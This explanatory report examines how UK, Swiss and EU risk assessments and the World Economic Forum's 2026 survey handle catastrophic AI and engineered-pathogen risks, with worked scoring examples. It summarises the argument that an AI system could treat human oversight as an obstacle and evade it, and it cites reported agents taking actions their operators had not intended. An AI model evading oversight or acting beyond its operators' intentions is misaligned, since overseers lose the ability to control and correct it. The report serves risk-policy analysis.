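# Why official risk assessments leave out catastrophic AI and engineered-pathogen risks, and how extreme outcomes can be included

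## Key terms, and how an official risk assessment is made

A national risk assessment is a government's comparison of the main hazards and threats to its country, usually by likelihood and impact. Some governments, including Britain's, keep the full assessment secret and publish a shorter version, called a national risk register, to help emergency planners, businesses and charities prepare. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. It has entries for river flooding and a nationwide power cut, but not for loss of control of AI, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain.

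In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of Britain's national risk assessment would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government treats AI as a long-term risk and assesses it elsewhere. He added that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. The government therefore considers the danger, but at least in public it does not compare it with floods and power cuts on a common scale, which is the main point of having a national assessment.

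Engineered pathogens, meaning disease-causing organisms that people have deliberately altered or made, are in a similar position. Governments plan for pandemics and often rank them near the top of their lists of risks, but they seldom assess one that could kill a large share of humanity. It is an open question whether these omissions are mistakes or defensible choices, and the answer depends on what the assessments are for and how much anyone can know about events that have never happened.

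### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a river that can burst its banks. Definitions of risk vary, but they usually combine what might happen, how bad it would be and how likely it is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines risk this way. The risk from the river also depends on who lives beside it and how well they can cope, which disaster researchers call vulnerability. British officials tend to reserve "hazard" for accidents and natural events and call deliberate attacks "threats".

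A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms humanity across several continents. Writers disagree about how serious the harm must be. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect the main proposals in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and many researchers have since used that figure as shorthand. Luke Kemp and colleagues prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to reserve the term for disasters without historical precedent. Sundaram and Mani call the first two thresholds arbitrary, and nobody has derived any particular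 number.

The choice of threshold still affects which events count as global catastrophes. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, or 5.4% of everyone alive, so it meets the 10 million threshold but not the 10% one. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, with upper estimates near 20 million, so whether it meets the 10 million threshold depends on the count used. The 10% threshold leaves almost no history to learn from. Sundaram and Mani name only the Black Death and a prehistoric volcanic eruption whose effects on humanity researchers dispute.

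Work on AI often uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, counts more than one million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in that sense is not estimating the chance of 800 million deaths.

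The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed these risks under the Act at the research organisation RAND, describe them as incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale". With this wording, officials don't have to agree on a threshold, but two analysts can consider the same event and disagree about whether it qualifies.

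Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in broader definitions, of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. US law defines it narrowly as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the broader definition, which also covers a collapse from which the survivors never recover, and perhaps a permanent worldwide tyranny. Sundaram and Mani's working definition falls between the two and covers extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. On most accounts, existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks, so a government that assessed all global catastrophic risks would cover existential ones too.

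### What catastrophe from AI and from synthetic biology means

People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI system that does what they want. An attacker might use a capable model to mount a cyber attack or make a weapon they otherwise couldn't.

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) set out the usual argument for how losing control of AI could cause human extinction. In this argument, developers build a system that plans better than people do and whose goals do not fully match theirs. The system treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it. It then pursues its goals at a scale that changes the conditions people need to live, and they die because the system is indifferent to them. Each step is open to challenge. Many leading AI researchers consider the outcome highly unlikely, while others take it seriously enough to have signed a public warning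 about extinction. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. Gradual loss may have no identifiable moment of failure, because people hand over decisions one at a time until they can no longer take them back.

There is now some evidence for the early part of the argument. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September of several incidents that summer in which AI agents, left to work on a task for hours or days, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had each reported cases. These incidents show that AI systems can act outside their operators' intentions, though they fall far short of a system that nobody can stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, list California's Senate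 Bill 53 and a federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, among recent legislative measures that address loss of control.

Synthetic biology, which British officials call engineering biology, is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones. The usual distinction is between accidents, in which a laboratory releases a dangerous organism by mistake, and attacks, in which a state or a small group releases one on purpose. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, advances in the field are lowering the cost and expertise that an attacker needs, although groups that would want a global catastrophe are presumably rare. They consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction. They cite one analysis that rates the chance of extinction from engineered agents as "extremely low" without ruling it out, and they consider robust estimates impossible. Killing a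 tenth of humanity would be much easier than killing everyone, so doubts about extinction do not rule out a catastrophe.

Specialists have also produced a definition that doesn't specify a death toll. In the version that Sundaram and Mani describe as widely accepted, a global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a sudden, extraordinary disaster that governments and the private sector could not control, even together. This is closer to how an emergency planner thinks, because it is based on what would overwhelm the response.

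### From a list of risks to a grid

The British procedure is a useful example because the government publishes its method. Officials first choose the risks, consulting departments, the devolved governments, scientists, industry and others. Each risk then has an owner, the department or agency that must assess it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that officials want a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, because many disasters have the same consequences and planners can prepare for those whatever the cause. For example, spare hospital capacity helps after an explosion and during an epidemic. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

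By this reasoning, officials can reasonably defend leaving out an exotic danger if its effects would resemble those of a danger already on the list. The reasoning works less well when the effects differ greatly in size, because a plan for thousands of deaths may be of little use if millions die.

The owner next writes a scenario for each risk, because the likelihood of a flood, for example, depends on how severe it is. This is usually the reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, officials imagine a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and add that the real share could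 be higher or lower. Officials use this kind of scenario because planning for the mildest version of a risk would leave the country unprepared, while planning for the worst imaginable one could use up the whole budget.

Readers can mistake the phrase "worst case" for an upper limit. In the 2025 edition, an accidental release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory received the lowest likelihood score and the second-lowest impact score. Those scores may be fair for the scenario that officials wrote, but they are not an estimate of the chance that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic.

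Once the scenario is fixed, the owner estimates how likely it is to happen at least once within a set period. For non-malicious risks such as storms and accidents, the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, the period is two years because, according to the UK government, these can change much more quickly. Past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Officials therefore weigh the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the three into a percentage (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*, 2023). Loss of control of AI does not fit either procedure well, because it has no long record of past cases and need not involve a human attacker whose intent an intelligence service could judge.

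The owner also scores the harm the scenario would do in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Officials combine these scores into one impact score, and count mainly effects on the UK even when the event happens abroad. Likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5. The table shows the two scales side by side, but a risk can have any combination of scores. The death tolls and costs in it are the indicators from the 2025 edition.

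| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The indicators appear to have carried over into 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that, in the new edition, a "moderate" cyber attack means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions.

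"Catastrophic" in this scheme can mean something far less severe than "global catastrophic", because the top impact band has a minimum but no maximum. An industrial accident that killed 1,500 people would score 5 for deaths, and so would a plague that killed a tenth of the British population, nearly seven million people. Similarly, the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. A disaster with a 3% chance of happening in the next hundred years, spread evenly, has about a 0.15% chance in any five years, which puts it in the bottom band along with events a thousand times rarer. Malicious and non-malicious risks are also hard to compare, because their likelihoods are assessed over two years and five years respectively. A 1% chance is about 0.5% a year over two years but about 0.2% a year over five, so two risks with the same score are not equally frequent if only one is malicious.

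Expert panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, along with specialists inside government, then challenge the result by looking for gaps, inconsistent scores and signs of groupthink. They review a figure that a department has already produced, whereas expert elicitation is a structured method of obtaining probability judgements from specialists in the first place.

Finally, officials place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. Both scales are logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the quantity by roughly the same amount. For example, a likelihood score of 3 means a chance about five times that of a score of 2. This lets a train crash and a pandemic fit on the same grid. Officials rated the impact of river flooding "significant" and its likelihood 1–5% in the 2025 edition, and the impact of a pandemic "catastrophic" and its likelihood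 5–25% in the 2026 edition. Some sensitive risks share a single position, the average of several scenarios.

On the page for an individual risk, lines around the dot show how unsure the assessors are. These lines are a sensible way to show ordinary uncertainty. They help less under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it, and so cannot agree on where the dot should go.

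### Acute and chronic risks

Only some risks go through this procedure. The British government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a problem that does damage over years, such as climate change or the spread of resistance to antibiotics. Officials took chronic risks out of the national assessment in 2022 and now treat them separately. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including AI and the expansion of engineering biology.

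The UK government's stated reasons are that chronic risks call for changes of policy more than emergency response, and that estimates of probability and impact are less effective for systemic and enduring problems. It instead uses scenarios about the future and studies of how systems interact. This approach seems right for much of what people fear from AI, such as a steady rise in disinformation, a loss of economic competitiveness or a gradual loss of control.

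A sudden loss of control of AI would be an acute risk in the government's sense, because it would be a discrete event that needs an emergency response. So would the release of an engineered pathogen. Classing a whole technology as a chronic risk can therefore remove a possible emergency from the one process that gives emergencies a likelihood and an impact. The UK government says that each time officials update the assessment, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those risks or make them worse. This requirement partly addresses the problem. It should catch an AI-assisted cyber attack, because cyber attacks already have an entry, but it offers no obvious place for an event that has no acute entry.

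### Thin tails, fat tails and expected loss

The error from leaving highly unlikely extremes out of an assessment depends on the kind of quantity being assessed. Human height has what statisticians call a thin tail. The tallest person on record was 2.72 metres tall, less than twice the average height. Adding that person to a room of a thousand people would raise the average height by only about a millimetre. An official planning doorways could therefore ignore such extremes with almost no error.

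Most outbreaks kill few people, but the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. If the 1918 pandemic, at a cautious 20 million deaths, were added to a list of a thousand outbreaks that killed a few hundred people each, the average would jump from a few hundred to about 20,000. This pattern is called a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but common enough to make up much of the total harm. Statisticians measure how fat a tail is with the tail exponent, which describes how fast the probability of events falls as they get larger. A lower exponent means a fatter tail.

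Expected loss puts the same idea into a single figure. It is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Imagine a hazard that, over five years, has a 10% chance of killing 100 people, a 1% chance of killing 1,000 and a 0.01% chance of killing a million. The expected loss is:

(10% × 100) + (1% × 1,000) + (0.01% × 1,000,000) = 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 deaths

The reasonable worst-case scenario for this invented hazard might well be the one with 1,000 deaths, since assessors could exclude a million deaths, at a chance of one in ten thousand, as a highly unlikely extreme. Leaving out that final term lowers the expected loss from 120 deaths to 20, which misses five-sixths of it. But assessors would also have the least evidence for that term. If the true chance of a million deaths is ten times smaller, the term contributes 10 deaths to a total of 30, and leaving it out misses a third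 of the expected loss.

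## What national risk registers include and leave out

Two studies from early 2023 examined governments' published risk assessments. Boyd and Wilson, writing in *Risk Analysis*, looked for global catastrophic and existential risks in five national assessments, none of which appeared to include many, if any. Kevin Kohler compared how nine European governments had assessed a pandemic, an electricity shortage, a nuclear accident, severe space weather and a volcanic eruption. His study is one of the *CSS Risk and Resilience Reports* from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich. According to PreventionWeb's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, he also included estimates from the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

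Kohler chose hazards that cross borders, so the countries in his sample face related dangers and their estimates should be fairly close. His study shows how governments handle the extremes of hazards they already know well, but not whether they overlook AI, which was not among the five hazards.

Boyd and Wilson's clearest example is a familiar hazard, volcanic eruptions. Norwegian officials have an entry for them in their assessment and mention in one sentence that a large eruption could "cool the earth by several degrees". Cooling on that scale could ruin harvests around the world. The officials do not discuss the global consequences, although such an eruption may be the most destructive event in any of the assessments.

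Boyd and Wilson call the exclusion of such risks a "critical process error". They made simple estimates of the expected deaths from several existential risks, counting only people alive today and the coming year. Some of the estimates were higher than the figure for all the usual natural hazards combined. The results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities, which Boyd and Wilson acknowledge are highly uncertain. It is harder to dispute their more modest argument that a government can't properly decide whether a risk deserves money until somebody has described it and compared it with other risks.

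### Estimates that differ by thousands of times

Officials might reasonably say that they cannot estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened, but their estimates for events that have happened are often unreliable too. Kohler found that the highest national estimate of the likelihood of a severe nuclear accident was up to 10,000 times the lowest, and that for a large volcanic eruption it was up to 5,000 times the lowest.

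Some of the differences between governments' assessments came from method. The chance of a reactor accident, for example, can be estimated from the ways the plant's systems could fail or from how often accidents have happened. Governments also used different datasets, and some reduced the severity of historical pandemics to allow for modern medicine. That adjustment seems fair for a new strain of influenza, but it would be much less safe for a pathogen designed to resist treatment.

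Two governments can both list "volcanic eruption" and prepare for events of completely different sizes. Boyd and Wilson report that Swiss officials put the chance of an eruption affecting Switzerland at 1 in 70,000, while British officials gave a range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. These can hardly be estimates of the same event. Kohler's baseline for a very large eruption in Europe, at least 6 on an explosivity scale that runs from 0 to 8, is about 1 in 3,000 a year. The British figure is far too high for an eruption of that size, so British officials presumably had in mind something smaller, like the Icelandic eruption whose ash closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010.

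Neither government mentions the risk of a size 7 eruption elsewhere in the world, which Boyd and Wilson put at 1 in 625 a year. The eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 was that large, and another could devastate farming worldwide. One in 625 a year is about 0.8% over five years, which would score 2 for likelihood on the British scale. The scale also covers rarer events, so rarity alone does not explain the omission. Officials probably considered the damage a nearby volcano would do to their own country but not the effect of a distant one on the food supply.

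Estimates can also change greatly between editions. In 2015 Swiss officials put the chance of an extreme solar storm, one that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field by 1,600 nanotesla, at 1 in 80 a year. In 2020 they put the chance of the same storm at 1 in 1,700. On the British scale, this change would have lowered the storm's likelihood score from 4 to 2. The officials explained the change by citing a mathematical analysis, which concluded that storms become less intense the longer it has been since the last one. Later evidence from radiocarbon in tree rings suggests that large storms may be much more common than scientists had thought, so the revision may have gone in the wrong direction.

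Boyd and Wilson conclude that uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving out global catastrophes, since governments already publish very uncertain figures for other risks. Their point about consistency is fair, but some uncertain estimates are easier to correct than others. Researchers can correct an estimate for solar storms using tree rings, which hold traces of past storms. There is no comparable record for loss of control of AI, so officials who published a figure for it would have no obvious way to discover that it was 20 times too high.

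### The European Commission's threshold

We can call an omission a mistake only if we have a standard for what an assessment should contain. The European Commission set one in its 2010 guidelines, which were meant to make different countries' assessments comparable. In *National disaster risk assessments in Europe*, Pursiainen and Rød trace this effort to the late 2000s. EU member states must now prepare an assessment every three years.

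The Commission asks governments to consider, at a minimum, every significant hazard with an annual probability of 1% or more. A hazard is significant if it would kill, seriously injure or permanently displace more than 50 people, cost more than €100 million and have serious political or social effects. The Commission also asks governments to consider less likely hazards, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, if the likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, which is roughly the total income of a country's residents and businesses in a year. It sets no minimum probability for these hazards. In an economy the size of Britain's, about £3 trillion, 0.6% is £18 billion, which any global catastrophe would exceed many times over.

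Boyd and Wilson, relying on Kohler, report that the European Commission also wants governments to look at least 25 to 35 years ahead, and they conclude that every global catastrophic risk belongs in a national assessment. But in its 2010 guidelines, the Commission sets a general horizon of one to five years, because a government typically needs about five years to plan investments against a risk. The Commission notes that some countries look 25 to 35 years ahead to spot broad trends and emerging risks, which it considers useful but does not require.

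A register's time horizon makes little difference to whether it includes pandemics, which could begin in any five-year period, but could determine whether it includes loss of control over AI. Officials who look five years ahead can leave that risk out if they judge that systems capable of it are more than five years away. Officials who look 30 years ahead would need a much stronger reason to do so.

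The guidelines have other limits as a test of whether a government has wrongly left out a hazard. To "consider" a hazard is less than to assess it, and a government could consider one, reject it and publish nothing. The guidelines also do not bind Britain, which has left the European Union, although Britain was one of seven countries whose joint paper the Commission cites for the five-year horizon. However, the Commission tells governments that their scenarios should consider "events and impacts which have so far not occurred", so the lack of a precedent does not excuse an omission under the guidelines. European reporting has continued to include rare disasters since then. The Commission's paper on the assessments that governments submitted in 2023 refers to their priority measures against "high-impact, low-probability risks".

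### AI in Britain's assessments

None of the seven new risks in the British register of July 2026 concerns loss of control of AI. Defence Online (2026) lists cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and interference in the democratic process. The UK government also describes new entries for serious disruption of the criminal justice system, accidental damage to the gas network and "digital resilience failure".

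Officials say several of the changes respond to recent events. They added digital resilience failure after a worldwide IT outage in July 2024, and the attack on water infrastructure after reports of real attacks on water companies. They revised the entry for a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events is a sensible way to improve a register, but it does not identify dangers that have yet to cause a disaster, and it tends to favour scenarios about as large as the last one.

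The 2026 register includes AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The UK government's guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate so that they are faster and take less skill. This approach leaves out disasters in which nobody intended harm.

The UK government's main treatment of AI is in its 2025 *Chronic risks analysis*. The four pages on AI concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They cover biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, privacy, lost jobs and falling tax revenue. The longer-term uncertainties include unemployment and an AI arms race that makes international agreement harder. The analysis does not name loss of control, and the closest it comes is the statement that progress may outpace safety measures. It gives no estimate of how many people any of these problems could kill.

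The method may have led officials to favour moderate scenarios. Their scenarios came partly from workshops, and they include instructions for organisations that want to run their own. Participants should look up to 20 years ahead and beyond, and should not reject an idea as too improbable at the first stage. But they should also avoid dwelling on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That advice suits a business planning its recruitment, but it excludes the worst outcomes, which matter most to someone trying to work out how bad things could get.

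Loss of control does appear on one official list, the science department's AI risk register. In his February 2026 answer, Jarvis added that this register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", across national security, defence, the economy and society. He gave no likelihood or impact for any of them. He also said that officials keep the national register under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, so loss of control could still be added.

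Another written question from the same day was about how the government rated current risk modelling for frontier AI. In his answer of March 2026, Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models, but did not say whether the modelling was good enough. Members of Parliament therefore know that officials have written down a loss-of-control scenario, but cannot tell from the answers how serious officials think it is.

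### Engineered pathogens in Britain's assessments

The British government does not ignore biological risks in general. In the foreword to the implementation report on the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), ministers write that these risks "regularly top the National Risk Register". They also call them an "existential threat to our way of life", using "existential" much more loosely than researchers do in the literature.

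The pandemic entry, rated as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely, covers a disease caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". The UK government does not specify in its guide whether the pathogen comes from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker, so the entry could cover an engineered pathogen, and much of the same preparation would help against it.

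A pandemic comparable to Covid-19 and one that killed a tenth of Britain's population would both score 5 for deaths. The scenario allows for half the population falling ill. If 0.6% of them died, which is Kohler's upper figure for the share of infected people whom Covid-19 killed, the toll would be about 200,000. If a fifth of them died, it would be nearly seven million, and the pandemic would meet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe if the same share of people died worldwide.

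The *UK National Risk Register 2025* covers deliberate releases in its chapter on terrorism, where chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks appear alongside hostage taking and assassination. The 2026 edition has three entries for attacks of this kind, at least one of them in the top band for impact. Assessing an attack by the attacker's intent and capability works for a poisoning or a bomb, where the harm depends on what the attacker has prepared. But a contagious pathogen could keep spreading long after the attack, and the result would look much more like the pandemic entry.

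Laboratory accidents also have their own entry, so an engineered pathogen could fall under pandemics, attacks or accidents. Even if each department assesses its own entry competently, nobody has to estimate the total chance that an engineered organism starts a pandemic.

In its *Chronic risks analysis*, the UK government warns that hostile groups could engineer pathogens as weapons against people, livestock or crops, and that even an accidental release could have "unforeseen cascading effects across an entire ecosystem". It says that cheaper tools, open-source resources and large language models have made misuse easier. The precautions it lists include guidance on screening orders for synthetic genetic material and a network to watch for outbreaks. Officials also expect that attackers could try to combine AI with engineering biology to make weapons. These elements could form a catastrophic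 scenario, but officials do not combine them into one.

The owners of acute risks must take chronic risks into account, but the published diagrams suggest that officials connect the two inconsistently. The AI diagram links AI to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a note that frontier AI may help to design bioweapons. The engineering biology diagram shows links to AI, state threats, climate change, biodiversity loss, supply chains and the collection of biological data, which are all chronic risks, but none to a pandemic or an attack. The diagrams show only examples, so the unpublished work may well be more complete.

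The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) takes a different view of unknown diseases. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, published in June 2026, a month before the national register, covers 22 risks over five years. UKHSA officials used much the same method as the register and ranked influenza and coronavirus pandemics highest. They left out disease X because they did not consider the method appropriate "for an entirely hypothetical threat". They expect that such a disease would resemble one of their existing scenarios, but admit that nobody can guarantee it. None of the 22 risks is an engineered organism or a deliberate release.

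So two groups of British officials, using similar methods in the same summer, disagreed about whether they could score a hypothetical disease. The Cabinet Office's answer shows that officials can score a disease without knowing which pathogen causes it if they assume how many people it infects. Officials could take the same approach to an engineered pathogen or an AI system, but they would have less history to guide their assumptions, and a score on a grid could make those assumptions look firmer than they are.

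### Switzerland and other countries

Switzerland has one of the most elaborate national assessments. About 270 experts helped officials assess 44 hazards for the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis* (2026). The experts estimated the likelihood and damage of a "major-intensity" scenario for each hazard using the Delphi method, in which specialists typically give their judgements separately and then revise them after seeing the group's answers. They rated pandemics and electricity shortages as the greatest risks, and judged that armed conflict, pandemics and earthquakes could do the most damage. The office's list of key findings mentions neither AI nor engineered pathogens.

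Swiss officials have avoided one weakness of the British grid. For hazards that nobody causes on purpose, they plot damage in billions of francs and frequency as once in so many years, so a reader can see when one disaster is ten times as costly as another. But the chart shows only the scenarios that were assessed, so it includes a major-intensity pandemic but not one 50 times worse.

According to Boyd and Wilson, Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched the scale of Covid-19. Even these categories would not separate Covid-19 from something worse. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war and the global cooling after it would affect a country that took no part in the fighting. They found the upper categories "seriously inadequate". Boyd and Wilson are critics of current practice and this was only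 one workshop, but it tested the method on an extreme catastrophe, which governments have seldom done in public.

New Zealand's government used a similar grid in 2011 and showed a human pandemic as both relatively likely and catastrophic. The Norwegian, Dutch and New Zealand examples come from older editions, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence of how governments treat the extremes of long-established hazards than of whether governments now include AI.

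### Missing hazards and missing extremes

Most of the hazards in these documents appear without their extreme versions. Besides pandemics, one example is the British register's entry for a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies. In 2026, the UK government gives it the same likelihood and impact scores as river flooding. Those scores may be defensible for a limited exchange far away, since officials count mainly the effects on Britain. They would make no sense for a war whose smoke cut harvests worldwide, and the grid does not show which of the two officials had in mind.

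Three entries in Britain's national risk register could cover engineered pathogens, but officials have not published a scenario in which such an organism spreads as widely as a pandemic and kills a much larger share of the people it infects.

The register has no entry for loss of control of AI, even for a mild case such as an AI agent that disrupts a hospital network for a week while its operators struggle to shut it down. The government could answer that plans for cyber attacks and digital failures already cover the consequences. This is probably true for the mild case but less convincing for a system that resists attempts to stop it, because plans for digital failures generally assume that engineers can isolate and repair whatever has gone wrong.

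This section describes only what governments publish. The UK government says that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas in its register, and the secret assessment behind the register may contain worse scenarios. Officials may therefore have considered a risk that the register omits, but businesses, charities and the public cannot use the unpublished assessment.

The two kinds of omission call for different remedies. The European Commission's 2010 guidelines quote ISO 31010, an international risk assessment standard that allows assessors to rank common problems and unlikely catastrophes as separate risks. British officials could therefore keep their current pandemic scenario and add a second, far deadlier one with its own likelihood. They already do something similar for power cuts, with separate entries for national and smaller failures. For loss of control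 of AI, they would first have to write an ordinary entry, choose a department to be responsible for it and decide what a reasonable worst case would be.

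## What global risk reports and perception surveys say

National officials mainly count the effects of a disaster on their own country, and they often look only about five years ahead. International reports cover the whole world and often the next decade, so a reader might expect them to include more about global catastrophes. The best known is the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the 21st edition. The Forum is a Swiss organisation that hosts a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos.

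### How the Forum ranks risks

The ranking comes from a survey that the Forum ran between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses from its network of businesspeople, academics, officials and others, and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and responses completed in less than two minutes. About 38% of respondents worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. Whatever their field, they all saw the same list of 33 risks, which ranged from inflation to ecosystem collapse.

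The World Economic Forum asked respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum meant severity to cover effects on people, the economy and natural resources worldwide. 1,105 people scored at least one risk. The Forum then ranked the risks by the simple average of their scores.

The survey asked about likelihood only in a separate question, in which respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals) came first with 18%. AI got 4% and infectious diseases 1%. These shares are not probabilities. If every respondent thought a trade war had a 60% chance of causing a crisis and a pandemic 10%, nobody would pick the pandemic and its share would be zero.

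The phrase "likely impact" is also ambiguous. Some respondents might score the harm a pandemic would do if it came, while others might score the harm they expect by 2028, allowing for the good chance that none comes. The Forum does not specify which harm to score.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
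| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |

AI rises more places in the ranking between the two periods than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests this is because respondents see AI's dangers as fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Both are plausible, and the scores don't distinguish between them. The ranks also exaggerate some differences, because the average scores for both periods all lie between about 2.5 and 6, and a small change in score can move a risk several places.

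The definitions make the results harder to interpret. The Forum defines the AI item as the "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, which covers both a biased hiring program and human extinction. A respondent who fears unemployment and one who fears extinction could both give it a 6, so readers cannot tell from AI's fifth place which outcome worried people.

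Engineered pathogens fall under three items, much as they do in Britain's register. "Infectious diseases" includes releases of man-made pathogens, the weapons item includes accidents at biological laboratories, and "frontier technologies" includes biotechnology. Each item also covers many other risks, and the weapons item includes both chemical plant accidents and nuclear war, so the published scores don't show how severe respondents thought an engineered pandemic would be.

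### What the Forum writes about AI and engineered pathogens

The report also has a longer chapter on AI, which covers jobs, people's sense of purpose, and military use, with the most detail on jobs. The World Economic Forum cites one estimate that new technology will add a net 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030, and another that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. The Forum's worst case for the labour market is high productivity alongside high unemployment. In the military section, it imagines an automated warning system that mistakes a missile test for an attack and sets off a conflict in seconds.

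The Forum calls loss of control of AI the "ultimate threat to societies", but gives it only two paragraphs. It describes a gradual loss, in which AI takes over more of what people do and human influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks. It adds that companies could stop understanding their own systems if AI agents do more of the research. It gives no probability, describes no scenario in which loss of control kills large numbers of people, and does not mention human extinction in its account of the risks.

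The Forum gives engineered pathogens even less space. It writes in the AI chapter that small groups may eventually use AI to design bioweapons, and in the chapter on quantum technologies that quantum simulations could speed up work on engineered pathogens, but it doesn't develop either point.

The Forum has been more direct in the past. In the tenth edition of its report, it warned that some of the risks from new capabilities such as synthetic biology and AI "could be existential", meaning that they could endanger the future of human life. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge, quoted the passage. In its 2026 chapter on the survey results, the Forum uses "existential" only for environmental risks. AI systems are far more capable now than they were then, so weaker technology cannot explain the change.

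### How an average can hide a catastrophe

The scoring method can affect how hazards rank. Suppose 100 people rate two hazards for the next ten years. The first is pollution that is certain to kill 100,000 people a year. The second is an engineered pandemic with a 1% chance of killing 800 million people and a 99% chance of not happening. Over the ten years, the expected death toll is one million from the pollution and eight million from the pandemic.

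All 100 people give the pollution a 4. Eighty of them take "likely impact" to mean what will probably happen, so they give the pandemic a 1. The other 20 imagine that the pandemic does happen and give it a 7. Its average score is:

(80 × 1 + 20 × 7) ÷ 100 = 2.2

The pollution therefore ranks well above the pandemic, even though it has an eighth of the expected deaths. If 60 people instead of 20 had imagined the pandemic happening, its average score would have been 4.6 and it would have ranked first, without anyone changing their mind about either hazard. The scale also stops at 7, so a pandemic that killed everyone could score no higher than one that killed a tenth of humanity.

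Asking about likelihood separately would remove the ambiguity but not the ceiling, which the British grid has too.

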